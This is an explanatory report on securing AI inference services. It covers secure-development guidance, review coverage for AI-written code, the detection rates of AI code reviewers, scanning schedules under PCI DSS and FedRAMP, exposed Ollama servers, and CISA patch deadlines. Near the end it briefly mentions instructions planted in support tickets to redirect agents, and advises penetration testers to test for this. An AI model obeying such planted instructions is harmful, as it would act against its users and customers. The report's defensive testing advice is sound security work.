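*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds recommendations on AI to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) general guidance for software developers. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a contract requires it. Like the PCI DSS clauses, it lets an organisation choose between human review and automated analysis, but it covers models in more detail. It recommends that organisations verify the integrity and origin of models they acquire, scan them before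 use, and protect weights with measures such as hashes and signatures. It treats code written by people and by AI the same, because all code needs evaluation before use. It also recommends that developers who find a flaw look for similar ones elsewhere in their software, a step that might have exposed more of the ShadowMQ copies.

NIST only asks organisations to "consider" safer file formats, under a task with low priority. ShadowMQ involved network messages rather than model files, but the danger came from the same pickle format, and scanners have failed to catch malicious pickle files. A new rule should therefore require a safe format where one exists. It should also name the NIST tasks it requires, because Booth and colleagues describe their guidance as a starting point and "not a checklist to follow". A contract that just demands compliance with the whole document leaves both sides unsure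 what the company has promised.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and leaves most of the steps to the manufacturer. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it under practical conditions. The ban therefore covers more than CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, but it doesn't cover every CVE, because some are in code that the product never runs.

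Deciding which flaws count as "known" is harder. A dated dependency check is good evidence about flaws with a CVE, but Lumelsky listed no CVE for Oligo's findings, which SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged. A manufacturer that had acknowledged a flaw in this way could hardly claim not to know about it. Covering only known flaws also gives manufacturers a reason not to look for others, though the Act reduces this incentive by separately requiring regular security tests and reviews.

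### Human review when AI writes most of the code

All these rules depend on reviewers having time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, it compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months as a control.

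By the end, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on only 21% of changes, down from 39%. They approved about half of all changes without comment, which would satisfy a rule that requires only a second person's approval.

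Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes as this happened. That is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality but weak evidence about security, because people undo a change when something visibly breaks, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. They also found no sign that reviewers were more careless with AI's work than with other changes. Changes attributed to AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size.

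The review figures come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the effect of AI cannot be separated from that of other changes there. Still, wherever output grows faster than the number of reviewers, each reviewer has more to review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

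### How many flaws AI reviewers find

The fall in human review matters more because AI reviewers still miss many vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes to projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. All but seven of the changes had introduced a vulnerability, and those seven had failed to remove one. Each model received the change, its description and the surrounding code, and scored only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The weakest, MiniMax M3, found 32.5% and the strongest, Grok 4.6, found 78.1%, with three other models statistically tied with Grok. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, also graded the answers, but a second AI grader agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts.

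In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) also scores finding the right file separately from identifying the cause. A developer who receives the wrong explanation may repair something harmless and leave the flaw in place. A release gate that counts any warning on the right file as a success would therefore overstate the AI reviewer's accuracy.

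Using several models helps less than it would if their misses were independent. In that case, the eight models together should have missed fewer than one of the 265 flaws, but they missed 23. The models also found only about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three quarters of the memory-handling errors. Flaws in agent tooling are often logic errors, such as one that lets a customer's agent read another customer's tickets through a tool server.

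Engineers at Airbnb got similar results when they tested three models on their own company's past security flaws (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*). The best model found 57% of 40 flaws (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%) when it reviewed the code change that had introduced each one. The engineers had improved the model's instructions before getting this result, and may have fitted them too closely to the test. When the models searched whole codebases for 49 known flaws, the best found 69%.

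Much less is known about false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not measure them, because a warning that doesn't match the known flaw may be about another real one. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports drove the share of confirmed flaws below 5%. People seeking a reward have more reason to submit bad reports than a company running its own tool, so this figure is not an estimate for release gates. But the paper also describes more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsing a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, which a single practical test disproved.

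AI review is cheap enough to run on every change, but a tool that misses a quarter or more of known flaws should not replace human reviewers where a mistake would be serious. Products sold as security tools don't always find more flaws. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's security plugin lowered the detection rate by 8.3 percentage points compared with the same model without it, while Anthropic's security tool raised detection by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost. An operator should test a tool on its own past flaws, as Airbnb did, and record how many of the tool's warnings its engineers confirm.

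### One planned release and one emergency patch

The example service's planned release includes 60 code changes, 300 outside packages, newly fine-tuned weights and a small outside model that filters abusive requests. AI wrote most of the code changes. The company treats the engineer who instructed the AI as the author, so the same engineer can't review them.

An AI reviewer reads all 60 changes. This costs about $26 with Opus 5.5 or $192 with Grok 4.6, based on the averages in Yang and colleagues' test. A second engineer also reads every change, and must write down what they checked for the twelve that affect logins, messages between servers, access to the weights or agents' credentials. At 30 minutes for each of those twelve and five minutes for each of the other 48, the engineers' review takes ten hours, or two and a half hours each if four share the work.

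One of the twelve changes includes a file whose header shows that the AI adapted it from another inference framework. The reviewer sends the change back because the file unpacks network messages with pickle. The analysis program had missed this, so the company adds a rule for that pattern.

The dependency check finds CVEs in three packages. Engineers update two. The flaw in the third is in a feature the service never uses, so the head of security records an exception that expires in 30 days. The new weights are already in SafeTensors format. The filter model is a pickle file, and although the scanner finds nothing wrong, engineers convert it in a sandbox and delete the original. At two gigabytes per second, hashing the one-terabyte weight file takes a little over eight minutes, and each server takes just as long to check it at startup. The release manager, who wrote and reviewed none of the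 changes, then approves the release.

At 21:00 on a Saturday three weeks later, the makers of the company's inference framework announce a flaw that attackers are already using and publish a fixed version. By 21:20 an engineer has set the gateway to reject the dangerous requests, which gives the company time to prepare a patch. The patch changes only the line that sets the framework's version number. A second engineer reads it and confirms that the downloaded package matches the hash the makers published. The automated checks finish at 22:00, and the on-call release manager approves the signed build at 22:10.

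The company skips the model-file check because those files have not changed, and the servers will still check their signatures. It keeps the second reader, even at night, because otherwise an attacker with one stolen account could invent an emergency to bypass the review. Engineers install the patch on one server, watch it for half an hour and then update the other nineteen in groups. All twenty are patched shortly before midnight.

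The one remaining task is to read the 2,000 lines that the framework's makers changed between the two versions. Because nobody has read them yet, the release manager records an exception due on Tuesday. If they are still unread by then, the manager must find a reader or sign an extension.

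## Scanning networks on a recurring schedule

Release checks can't catch flaws that researchers discover after release or settings that engineers later change by hand, so operators also scan their networks repeatedly. A scanner is a program that contacts each machine on a list of targets, identifies its software and settings, and compares them with a database of known problems. Most scanning rules specify how often to scan, but even a daily scan misses any machine that isn't on the list.

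### From the list of machines to the rescan

The operator starts with a list of everything it runs, including virtual machines and rented storage. It checks that list with a sweep, which sends a short message to every address in the operator's range and records which ones reply. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, a 2022 directive on scanning in federal agencies, calls this "asset discovery". The sweep usually needs no special login rights.

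The next scan runs from the public internet to show what any stranger could reach. At each public address, the scanner tries the ports, which are the numbered entry points where programs accept connections. It identifies the program behind each open port, often from the name and version that the program sends back.

A scan from inside the network covers the machines behind the gateway. Without a login, the scanner can only try ports. With credentials, it can read each machine's installed packages, missing updates and settings. CISA also accepts a small reporting program on each machine instead. The scanner's account can log in to almost every machine, which makes it a target for intruders. Under FedRAMP's rules for federal cloud suppliers, companies should not weaken a machine's security to make scanning easier, for instance by opening a new path to the weight store.

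Someone then compares the results with the list. A machine that replied to the sweep but isn't listed probably has no owner and gets no repairs. A listed machine that rejected the scanner's login is easier to overlook, because its report may be short and look clean.

Engineers also have to confirm the findings. A scanner that relies on version numbers will flag a program even if its maker fixed the flaw without changing the number. FedRAMP (2026) defines a false positive as a finding where the flaw was never present in an exploitable state. This includes vulnerable code that a machine never loads. A company can't improve its record by relabeling a flaw it has since repaired as a false positive.

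The last step is to scan again after the repair. An engineer may install a corrected package but leave the old program running in memory until the next restart. Delaying the restart is tempting on the example service's inference servers, where checking the weights adds more than eight minutes to every restart. A rescan that checks only the installed version would miss the old program still running.

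### What scans find on servers, weight stores and tool servers

An inference server should not reply to a scan from outside the network, and any reply is a finding. A scan run with credentials from inside the network shows which versions of the inference framework and processor drivers are installed, and which ports accept messages from other servers.

An attacker can still reach an inference server even if an outside scan finds no vulnerabilities. Customers' text passes through the gateway to the server, so an attacker can trigger a flaw in how the framework handles text from anywhere. FedRAMP's definition of an internet-reachable vulnerability covers this case because it includes vulnerabilities on machines that have no direct route to the internet but act on data from it.

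The findings from scanning a weight store depend on how the company stores the weights. If they are on the company's own server, a scan with credentials can read the software versions and file permissions. Rented cloud storage has no operating system for the customer to log in to, so the company has to read the settings through the cloud provider's interface. These settings show whether the store is public and which accounts can read it, but a person has to decide whether each account needs that access.

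Scans of a tool server find outdated packages, open ports and missing login checks. They usually won't show that the credentials an agent uses to read a customer's tickets also let it delete those tickets, because that permission is set in the customer's ticket system.

### How often the rules require scans

PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, requires vulnerability scans from inside and outside the network at least once every three months. In *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"*, PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, gives 90 days as the maximum gap between scans and expects companies to finish any required repairs in the same period.

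Only a firm on PCI SSC's approved list may perform the outside scan, which covers internet-facing systems, according to the council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024). PCI SSC explains elsewhere that a passing scan has no automatic failures, such as default passwords, and no vulnerability with a severity score of 4.0 or higher out of 10. WithPCI's *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed* adds that companies must rescan as needed to confirm their repairs.

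Logging in during internal scans was only a recommendation until 31 March 2025, according to Compass IT Compliance's *A Closer Look at PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning Requirements*. The assessor reads the past year's reports and checks that the company resolved all high-risk and critical findings, that the scanner has current vulnerability data and that a qualified person ran it. These steps, which WithPCI reproduces, don't include comparing the reports with a list of machines, so an assessor has to ask separately whether the scans covered every machine. At its first assessment, a company may need only one recent passing scan instead of four if, among other conditions, it has a written policy of scanning every three months, according to the copy of the standard on SECURITM, a compliance site.

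BOD 23-01 is stricter and addresses coverage directly. Federal civilian agencies must run an automated sweep for machines every 7 days and start a vulnerability scan of every machine they find every 14 days. They only have to start the scan on that schedule because CISA accepts that scanning a large network may take longer. They must also update the scanner's database within 24 hours of each release. If CISA asks about a particular flaw, agencies must start looking for it within 72 hours and provide the available results within 7 days of the request.

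The directive excludes containers, which are packaged programs that operators start and discard as needed. Inference frameworks often run in them. The directive still covers the machine underneath, but a scan of that machine may not include the container's contents, so an agency with its own inference servers should also scan the template from which the containers start. The directive also excludes hosted software that another company manages, so it probably doesn't cover the example service while the agency is an ordinary customer. It would cover a separate system that the company ran on the agency's behalf.

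BOD 23-01 still appears to be in force, although CISA retired several other directives in 2026. In January it closed ten emergency directives, now tagged "closed" on its website, as Greig reported for Recorded Future News. BOD 26-04, the June directive on repairs, revoked two more, according to ExecutiveGov, and CISA (2026) named BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 as the directives it harmonises. BOD 23-01 was in neither group, but an agency should check its page for a "closed" tag before relying on it.

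### FedRAMP's move away from monthly scans

Most cloud services with FedRAMP's older type of certification, Rev5, have scanned monthly. On 16 June 2026, six days after BOD 26-04, FedRAMP (2026) called that process "insufficient" and brought forward its replacement from June 2027. The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. Services that need longer can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027.

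FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to look for vulnerabilities "systematically, persistently, and promptly". Scanning is one accepted method, along with penetration tests, bug bounties, and supplier monitoring. FedRAMP's older guidance mostly dealt with flaws that have CVE numbers, but the new rules cover any weakness, including a publicly accessible store of model weights or an out-of-date statement in the provider's security records.

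The recommended intervals depend on the certification's class. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, Classes B, C and D match the older low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is for pilots. "Drift" is a change that takes a machine away from its intended and assessed state, such as a new program or a wider permission.

| What to check for vulnerabilities | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
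|---|---|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of similar machines | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Everything likely to drift | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Everything else | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |

Providers "should" meet all these intervals, but they don't have to. The mandatory intervals are for a narrower task, confirming that each machine still operates as intended and documented. Under 20x, the newer type of certification, Class B services must do this every 7 days and Class C services every 3 days. Under Rev5, Classes C and D must do it once a month. FedRAMP rejected monthly scanning as too slow, but it sets no shorter mandatory interval for a Rev5 service's machines. All providers must check policies, staff procedures and other non-technical matters every three months.

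The word "should" does not allow providers to ignore the table. FedRAMP's June notice describes another "should" rule, on repairing known exploited vulnerabilities, as a requirement unless there are valid technical reasons not to comply. A company that scans less often than the table recommends should therefore record its reason.

Providers may scan a sample of "effectively identical" machines unless this makes detection less efficient or effective. Sampling suits the example service's twenty inference servers because they all run the same build. If a new flaw affects that build, a scan of any five servers will find it. But if an engineer has altered one server by hand, a random sample of five has a one-in-four chance of including it, so the company also needs to scan all twenty at a longer interval.

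FedRAMP also requires providers to treat failures in their detection process as vulnerabilities. If a scanner has failed to log in to a server for a month, the provider must track and fix the login failure, even if the server turns out to have no flaws.

### Three counts of open Ollama servers

Published surveys of Ollama, free software for running open models on one's own machine, show how easily an outside scan can find an AI server that its owner has left open. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it does not ask for a login.

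Cisco published the smallest count, 1,139 servers, in September 2025. It searched Shodan, a public index of internet-connected devices, for Ollama's name and usual port, then sent each server a harmless test prompt. Only 214 had a model that responded, but the rest were still open to strangers, who could have uploaded their own models.

The largest count, 175,108 different servers over 293 days, comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. The Hacker News (2026) reported the study in January and rounded the number to 175,000. In April 2026, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, an article in the newsletter Insecure Stack, reported more than 25,000 servers from a single Shodan search.

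Most of the 22-fold increase reported in the newsletter article seems to come from a difference in search method. The article says it repeated Cisco's query and that better indexing by Shodan can't explain the increase. But Cisco's example looked for the word "Ollama" on one port, while the April search used Shodan's own product label, which isn't tied to a port. SentinelLABS's data also support this explanation. Its scanners recorded 7.23 million sightings, or about 24,700 a day. If they recorded each reachable server roughly once a day, about 25,000 servers were already open on a typical day in 2025, the year Cisco found 1,139.

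SentinelLABS reached a much higher total because it counted every server that appeared at any time during the 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. Many were on home or other telecom networks, where a machine's address can change. If the study identified servers by address, it may have counted some several times. Therefore, 25,000 is the better estimate of how many servers were open at once, and 175,000 is closer to the number open at some point.

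None of the surveys shows how many operators breached a security duty. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method, and the newsletter article notes that an outsider can't distinguish a student's project from a company handling customer data. The surveys also don't show how many servers were attacked or what share of all AI servers is open. They provide little evidence about stolen weights, since most of the servers ran public models such as Llama, although Cisco saw some model names that suggested private training. None of the three surveys mentions removing decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

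The surveys show that an open server can expose more than free computing time. Nearly half of the servers in SentinelLABS's study advertised tool use, so a stranger might be able to act on other systems through them. The newsletter describes a test on a private machine, which confirmed that anyone who can reach Ollama can delete a model without logging in. Ollama also lets them create a model with new standing instructions.

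A scan that looks only for CVEs could easily miss an open Ollama server because the software is working as designed. In March 2026, the security company Tenable added a check for open Ollama servers to its Nessus scanner, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. A finding with that score would cause a PCI DSS external scan to fail. A scanner that lacks such a check may list the open port without a warning, so an engineer has to notice that the port shouldn't be open.

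### When to use a penetration test

Scanners also struggle with flaws that nobody has catalogued. A scanner that matches version numbers with CVEs would have missed SGLang's unsafe message handling, for which Lumelsky listed no CVE. Scans record the state of a machine but show little about who is using it. An intruder with stolen credentials logs in like an employee, and only access logs might show that the login came at an odd hour or from an unusual place. Scans also won't detect an instruction planted in a support ticket.

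A penetration test can find some of these problems. The operator hires people to try to break in, and they can combine weaknesses that look minor separately. At the example service, the gateway's logs might contain an access key that works on the agent runtime, which might have a network route to the weight store. A scanner could report these three weaknesses separately or miss them all, but a tester would report that together they let a stranger reach the weights.

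The company should order a penetration test when it needs to know whether its barriers work together, such as when it first connects agents to a new kind of customer system or redesigns the network around the weight store. Testers of agent tooling should also plant instructions in tickets and documents, since ordinary network tests leave this out. FedRAMP includes penetration tests among its detection methods, and WithPCI's *Requirement 11* lists them alongside scans in PCI DSS. They can't replace scans, because a test covers the network only as it was that week, and an engineer may open a new port the week after.

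### The example service's schedule and a missed server

Suppose the example service has a 20x certification in Class C and handles card payments through its billing system. Its list has twenty-five entries: the twenty inference servers, the gateway, the weight store, the agent runtime, the tool server and the billing system.

| Interval | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Scan the listed public addresses from outside | Company's choice |
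| Every 3 days | Confirm that all listed machines operate as documented | FedRAMP, mandatory |
| Every 3 days | Scan five inference servers with credentials, in rotation | FedRAMP, recommended |
| Every 7 days | Sweep all company addresses and compare the replies with the list | Company's choice, following BOD 23-01 |
| Every 14 days | Scan the other machines with credentials and check the weight store's settings | FedRAMP, recommended |
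| Every 3 months, at most 90 days apart | Scan the billing system from inside, and from outside through an approved firm | PCI DSS |
| Every 3 months | Check policies and staff procedures | FedRAMP, mandatory |

The rotation covers all twenty inference servers in four rounds, so the company scans each one every 12 days and stays within the 14-day interval. It also scans a sample after each release, as FedRAMP recommends.

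One Wednesday, an engineer starts another inference server by hand to compare two versions of the model. She gives it a public address so that she can use it from home. The server downloads the weights from the store and runs an old version of the inference framework. The release system normally adds new servers to the list, but she hasn't used it, so this one isn't listed.

On Thursday the scanner checks five inference servers from the list and finds nothing wrong. The daily outside scan of the public addresses of the gateway and the billing system also finds nothing wrong. Friday's report to management is correct that the company has covered all twenty-five listed machines on schedule, but there is now a twenty-sixth machine that is not on the list.

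On Monday the weekly sweep gets a reply from an address that isn't on the list. The scanner can't log in because the new server has no account for it. A scan from outside finds an open port that accepts prompts without a login. The security team blocks the public address, finds the engineer and copies the server's logs in case an intruder has used it, then deletes the server's weights and switches it off. A second outside scan gets no reply, and another sweep finds twenty-five machines.

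The server was open for five days. If the company had scanned its addresses only once a quarter, the server could have stayed open for three months before anyone began the repair, plus the time allowed for repairs. Under FedRAMP's rules, the company must also treat the gap in its scanning as a vulnerability. It changes the daily outside scan to cover every public address it owns, including any that aren't on the list.

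Even that change would not have helped if the engineer had rented the server through a personal cloud account, because its address would not have belonged to the company. The best place to look would have been the weight store's log, which would have shown twenty-one machines downloading the weights when the company's list had only twenty inference servers.

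## Setting and meeting deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities

Scans only find flaws, so security rules also limit how long an operator may leave a flaw unrepaired. CISA's BOD 26-04, which replaced two older directives, sets these limits for US federal civilian agencies. One of the older directives gave agencies 14 days to repair known exploited vulnerabilities with recent CVE numbers and six months for older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Under the new directive, the deadline depends on both the flaw and the machine, so an agency may have three days to repair a flaw on one server and two weeks to repair the same flaw on another.

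### The directive's four questions

The agency answers four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine. The definitions below follow *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

1. Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if people without a login, or people the agency has no reason to trust, can reach it over a public network.
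2. Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list?
3. Can attackers automate the attack? They can if a program can reliably do everything from finding a target to exploiting the flaw.
4. Does the flaw give an attacker total control? Access to all the information on the machine also counts as total. Anything less is partial.

Under the fourth definition, a flaw that let a stranger read everything on an inference server, including the weights, would count as total even if the stranger could not run commands there. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for flaws with CVE numbers, but only the agency can answer the first.

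The sixteen possible combinations lead to the following deadlines. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* reproduces the same sixteen as the directive's Table 1.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on KEV list, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not on KEV list, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
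| On KEV list, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check for compromise |
| On KEV list, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check for compromise | 3 days | 3 days and check for compromise |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine.

Press accounts differ on when the three-day deadline applies. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* illustrates it with a flaw that meets all four criteria, while Federal News Network reports that three are enough. The table supports Federal News Network's account, because it sets a three-day deadline for every combination with three or four "yes" answers and for no others. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, also told reporters "three or more", according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

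ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for IT service companies, advises readers to move everything "internal-only" down a tier. An agency that did this with its own inference servers behind a gateway could miss a deadline, because even on an unexposed machine, a KEV flaw must be fixed within three days if attackers can automate its exploitation and it gives them total control.

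### When the clock starts

Dawson explains in *Three days to remediate* that the period for fixing a flaw starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV list or when the agency finds the flaw on a machine and updates its entry in the federal reporting dashboard, whichever comes first. The maker's release of a patch doesn't affect the start. ENKVA gives the same two events and adds that the days are calendar days. For instance, CISA listed a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software on Friday 12 June 2026, with a due date of Monday 15 June.

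The deadline for fixing a flaw on the KEV list runs from the day it is listed, so an agency that finds its copy on the fifth day has already missed a three-day deadline. BOD 23-01 requires a routine scan only every 14 days, so the agency can't wait for the next one and needs a current list of its software that someone can search within hours of the announcement. For a flaw that is not on the KEV list, the deadline runs from the day the agency finds it, so an agency that scans rarely gets a later deadline. A new rule could remove that advantage by also counting from the day a scan was due.

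Deadlines also change when the answers change. Suppose an exposed server has an automatable flaw that gives partial control. The agency has 14 days to fix it, but on the tenth day CISA adds the flaw to the KEV list and the limit becomes three days. If those three days run from discovery, the deadline passed a week ago. CISA's catalog counts due dates from the day of listing, so the sensible reading is that the agency has until day 13. A new rule should state which date the limit runs from.

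### Checking whether an attacker got in first

A patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. In three of the sixteen combinations, the agency must also check quickly for signs of a break-in, which CISA calls "forensic triage". All three involve a KEV flaw that gives attackers total control, and either the machine is exposed, attackers can automate the attack, or both. If neither is true, the table allows 14 days to fix such a flaw and requires no check, although Tenable describes the check as mandatory for every KEV flaw that gives total control.

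CISA's guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, recommends that the agency decide within two hours of the KEV listing whether the check applies and which machines it covers. During the first day, staff should copy the evidence that would disappear if a machine lost power, then install the patch and contain the affected systems. They should analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report on the third.

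The order matters because many patches need a restart, which erases the machine's memory and any trace of an intruder's program that existed only there. A copy of an AI inference server's memory may contain the model weights, so the operator must protect that copy as carefully as the weight store.

### FedRAMP's times for cloud suppliers

From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP applies a related system to the cloud services it certifies. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the provider to first evaluate each flaw it detects, deciding whether exploitation is likely, whether data from the internet can trigger the flaw, and how badly exploitation could affect federal agencies. The provider should do this within 14 days of detection in Class A, 7 in Class B, 5 in Class C and 2 in Class D.

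The impact scale runs from N0, where harm to an agency is extremely unlikely, to N5, where exploitation could debilitate more than one agency. At N4, exploitation could debilitate one agency or disrupt several, and at N3 it could disrupt one. FedRAMP added N0 on 5 October 2026 so that providers can record that they have completely removed the risk to agencies.

After the evaluation, a second period begins. FedRAMP recommends these maximum times for Class C, the class of the example service:

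| Impact on agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

For the most urgent flaws, Classes A and B have four days and Class D has 12 hours. Within the time shown, the provider can either remove the flaw or mitigate it enough to bring its impact down to a lower rating, which has a longer limit. However, providers should remove known exploited vulnerabilities by the due date in CISA's catalog, even if they have already fully mitigated them.

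FedRAMP also requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. The directive has no such default. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA has published ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs. His company, VulnCheck, sells ratings for the rest, but if his figure is right, agencies would have to judge more than half of all CVEs themselves.

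In the directive's table, the assumption would often shorten the deadline. An exposed machine with a total-control flaw that isn't on the KEV list would have 3 days instead of 14, and one with a partial-control flaw would have 14 days instead of 60. This is a good default for a new rule because an operator who wants more time has to produce the evidence.

FedRAMP says it has confirmed with CISA that providers who follow its rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations, but the two sets of deadlines don't always match. For example, an agency has three days to remove a flaw that is exposed, automatable and gives total control, even if it is not on the KEV list. A Class C provider that rates the same flaw N4 has up to five days to evaluate it and four more to mitigate it. FedRAMP's explanation is that a provider doesn't need to fully remove a flaw once it has mitigated it enough that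 attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the machine. If the agency's contract uses the directive's table, the supplier still has only three days.

### Three flaws in the example service

The first flaw, in the inference framework, is the one the company patched on a Saturday night. Suppose CISA adds it to the KEV list on Sunday. An attack program can find gateways and send them the dangerous requests, and an attacker who can run commands on the servers has total control of them.

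The directive's table sets a three-day deadline and requires a check for compromise whether or not the inference servers count as publicly exposed. Their exposure is debatable, since requests reach them only through the gateway and only from customers with an access key. FedRAMP's due date comes from the KEV catalog. The company finished patching before midnight on Saturday, so it met both deadlines.

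It still has to look for an intruder, because attackers were using the flaw before the gateway began to reject their requests at 21:20. FedRAMP also requires providers to assess whether anyone has exploited a flaw. If the engineers restarted the servers before copying their memory, they have only the logs to examine.

The second flaw is in the gateway's own software and lets a stranger read fragments of other customers' requests. It is not on the KEV list. The gateway is exposed, and the flaw gives an attacker partial control. CISA has published no rating for automation, so the company assumes that attackers can automate the attack. The directive's table gives 14 days for this combination. Engineers then show that the attack works only if a customer's employee opens a prepared link, a step that an attacker can't reliably automate. That evidence extends the directive's limit to 60 days. FedRAMP's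 limit is still 16 days after evaluation if exploitation remains likely and the company rates the effect on its federal customer N3. The company plans to fix the flaw within 14 days.

The third flaw is in the weight store's operating system and lets anyone with an ordinary login take over the machine. The flaw is not on the KEV list, the machine is not exposed, and the company cites the need for a login as evidence that exploitation cannot be automated. The directive's table therefore lets the company wait until the next upgrade to fix it.

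FedRAMP's rules may require even less, because they rate a flaw by its harm to agencies. A thief who copies the weights learns nothing about the agency's tickets, and if the thief alters the weights, the servers' signature check will reject the file. The company could reasonably choose N1, meaning minimal effects on agencies, for which FedRAMP sets no fixed deadline. The flaw could still let a thief take the model the company spent its money on.

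| | Inference framework | Gateway | Weight store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly exposed | Debatable | Yes | No |
| On KEV list | Yes | No | No |
| Automatable | Yes | Presumed, until evidence shows otherwise | No, with evidence |
| Control | Total | Partial | Total |
| Directive's table | 3 days and check for compromise | 14 days, or 60 with the evidence | Next upgrade |
| FedRAMP, Class C | KEV catalog's due date | 16 days after evaluation | No fixed time |
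| Company's own deadline | Same night | 14 days | 14 days |

The company sets the last deadline itself, allowing at most 14 days to fix any flaw that gives an attacker total control of a machine holding weights, whatever the other answers are. An operator with secret weights needs a rule like this because neither federal scheme ranks flaws by the value of a stolen model.

The third flaw also shows the risk of judging flaws one at a time. Securin's *SSVC just got teeth* describes two flaws that an agency could defer if it judged each separately, but that together take an attacker from an exposed server to control of the internal network. At the example service, the deferred flaw would let a thief with a stolen employee login take the weights. FedRAMP asks providers to consider how a new flaw interacts with earlier ones, but the directive's table has no question about this.

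### How long a flaw stays open on average

The length of time a flaw stays open also depends on how soon the operator finds it. If flaws are equally likely to appear at any moment between two scans, they wait half the interval on average before a scan finds them. Hence:

mean time open = scan interval ÷ 2 + evaluation time + repair time

An operator that scans every 30 days, evaluates in 5 days and repairs in 14 days leaves a flaw open for an average of 15 + 5 + 14 = 34 days. One that scans daily, evaluates in 2 days and repairs in 3 days leaves it open for an average of 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5 days. Flaws that appear just after a scan stay open longest, for 49 and 6 days respectively.

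More than half of that improvement comes from scanning. If the first operator cut its repair time from 14 days to 3 and changed nothing else, the average would fall only to 23 days. A rule that sets a three-day repair deadline without limiting the scan interval and the evaluation time therefore has much less effect than its drafters may expect. The example service scans a sample of its inference servers every three days. If the company used all the time FedRAMP allows, a flaw rated N4 that affects all its inference servers could stay open for 1.5 + 5 + 4 = 10.5 days on average.

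The formula assumes that the first scan after the flaw appears will detect it. It counts time from when a scanner could recognise the flaw, so it leaves out the months or years when only an attacker knew about it. An operator can drop the scan term if it reads the announcement and finds the affected machines on its software list, as the example service did that Saturday.

### Attacks that start within hours

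In one case, attackers reportedly began exploiting a flaw in LMDeploy, a framework for running language models, about 12.5 hours after its advisory appeared. Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04* found that, among flaws with a published method of attack, attackers exploited 28.3% within 24 hours of disclosure. Action1 sells patching software, and its figure excludes the many flaws without a published attack. Attackers exploit only about 1% of CVEs, according to Carpenter (2026) in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*.

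An attacker who starts after 12.5 hours would have about five days against the faster of the two operators above. Shortening the repair deadline further can't close this gap, because a daily scan alone takes 12 hours on average to find a flaw, and engineers then have to test the patch. Attacks also sometimes start before a patch is available. Attackers were exploiting the PeopleSoft flaw before Oracle released its fix on 10 June, and CISA's deadline fell five days later.

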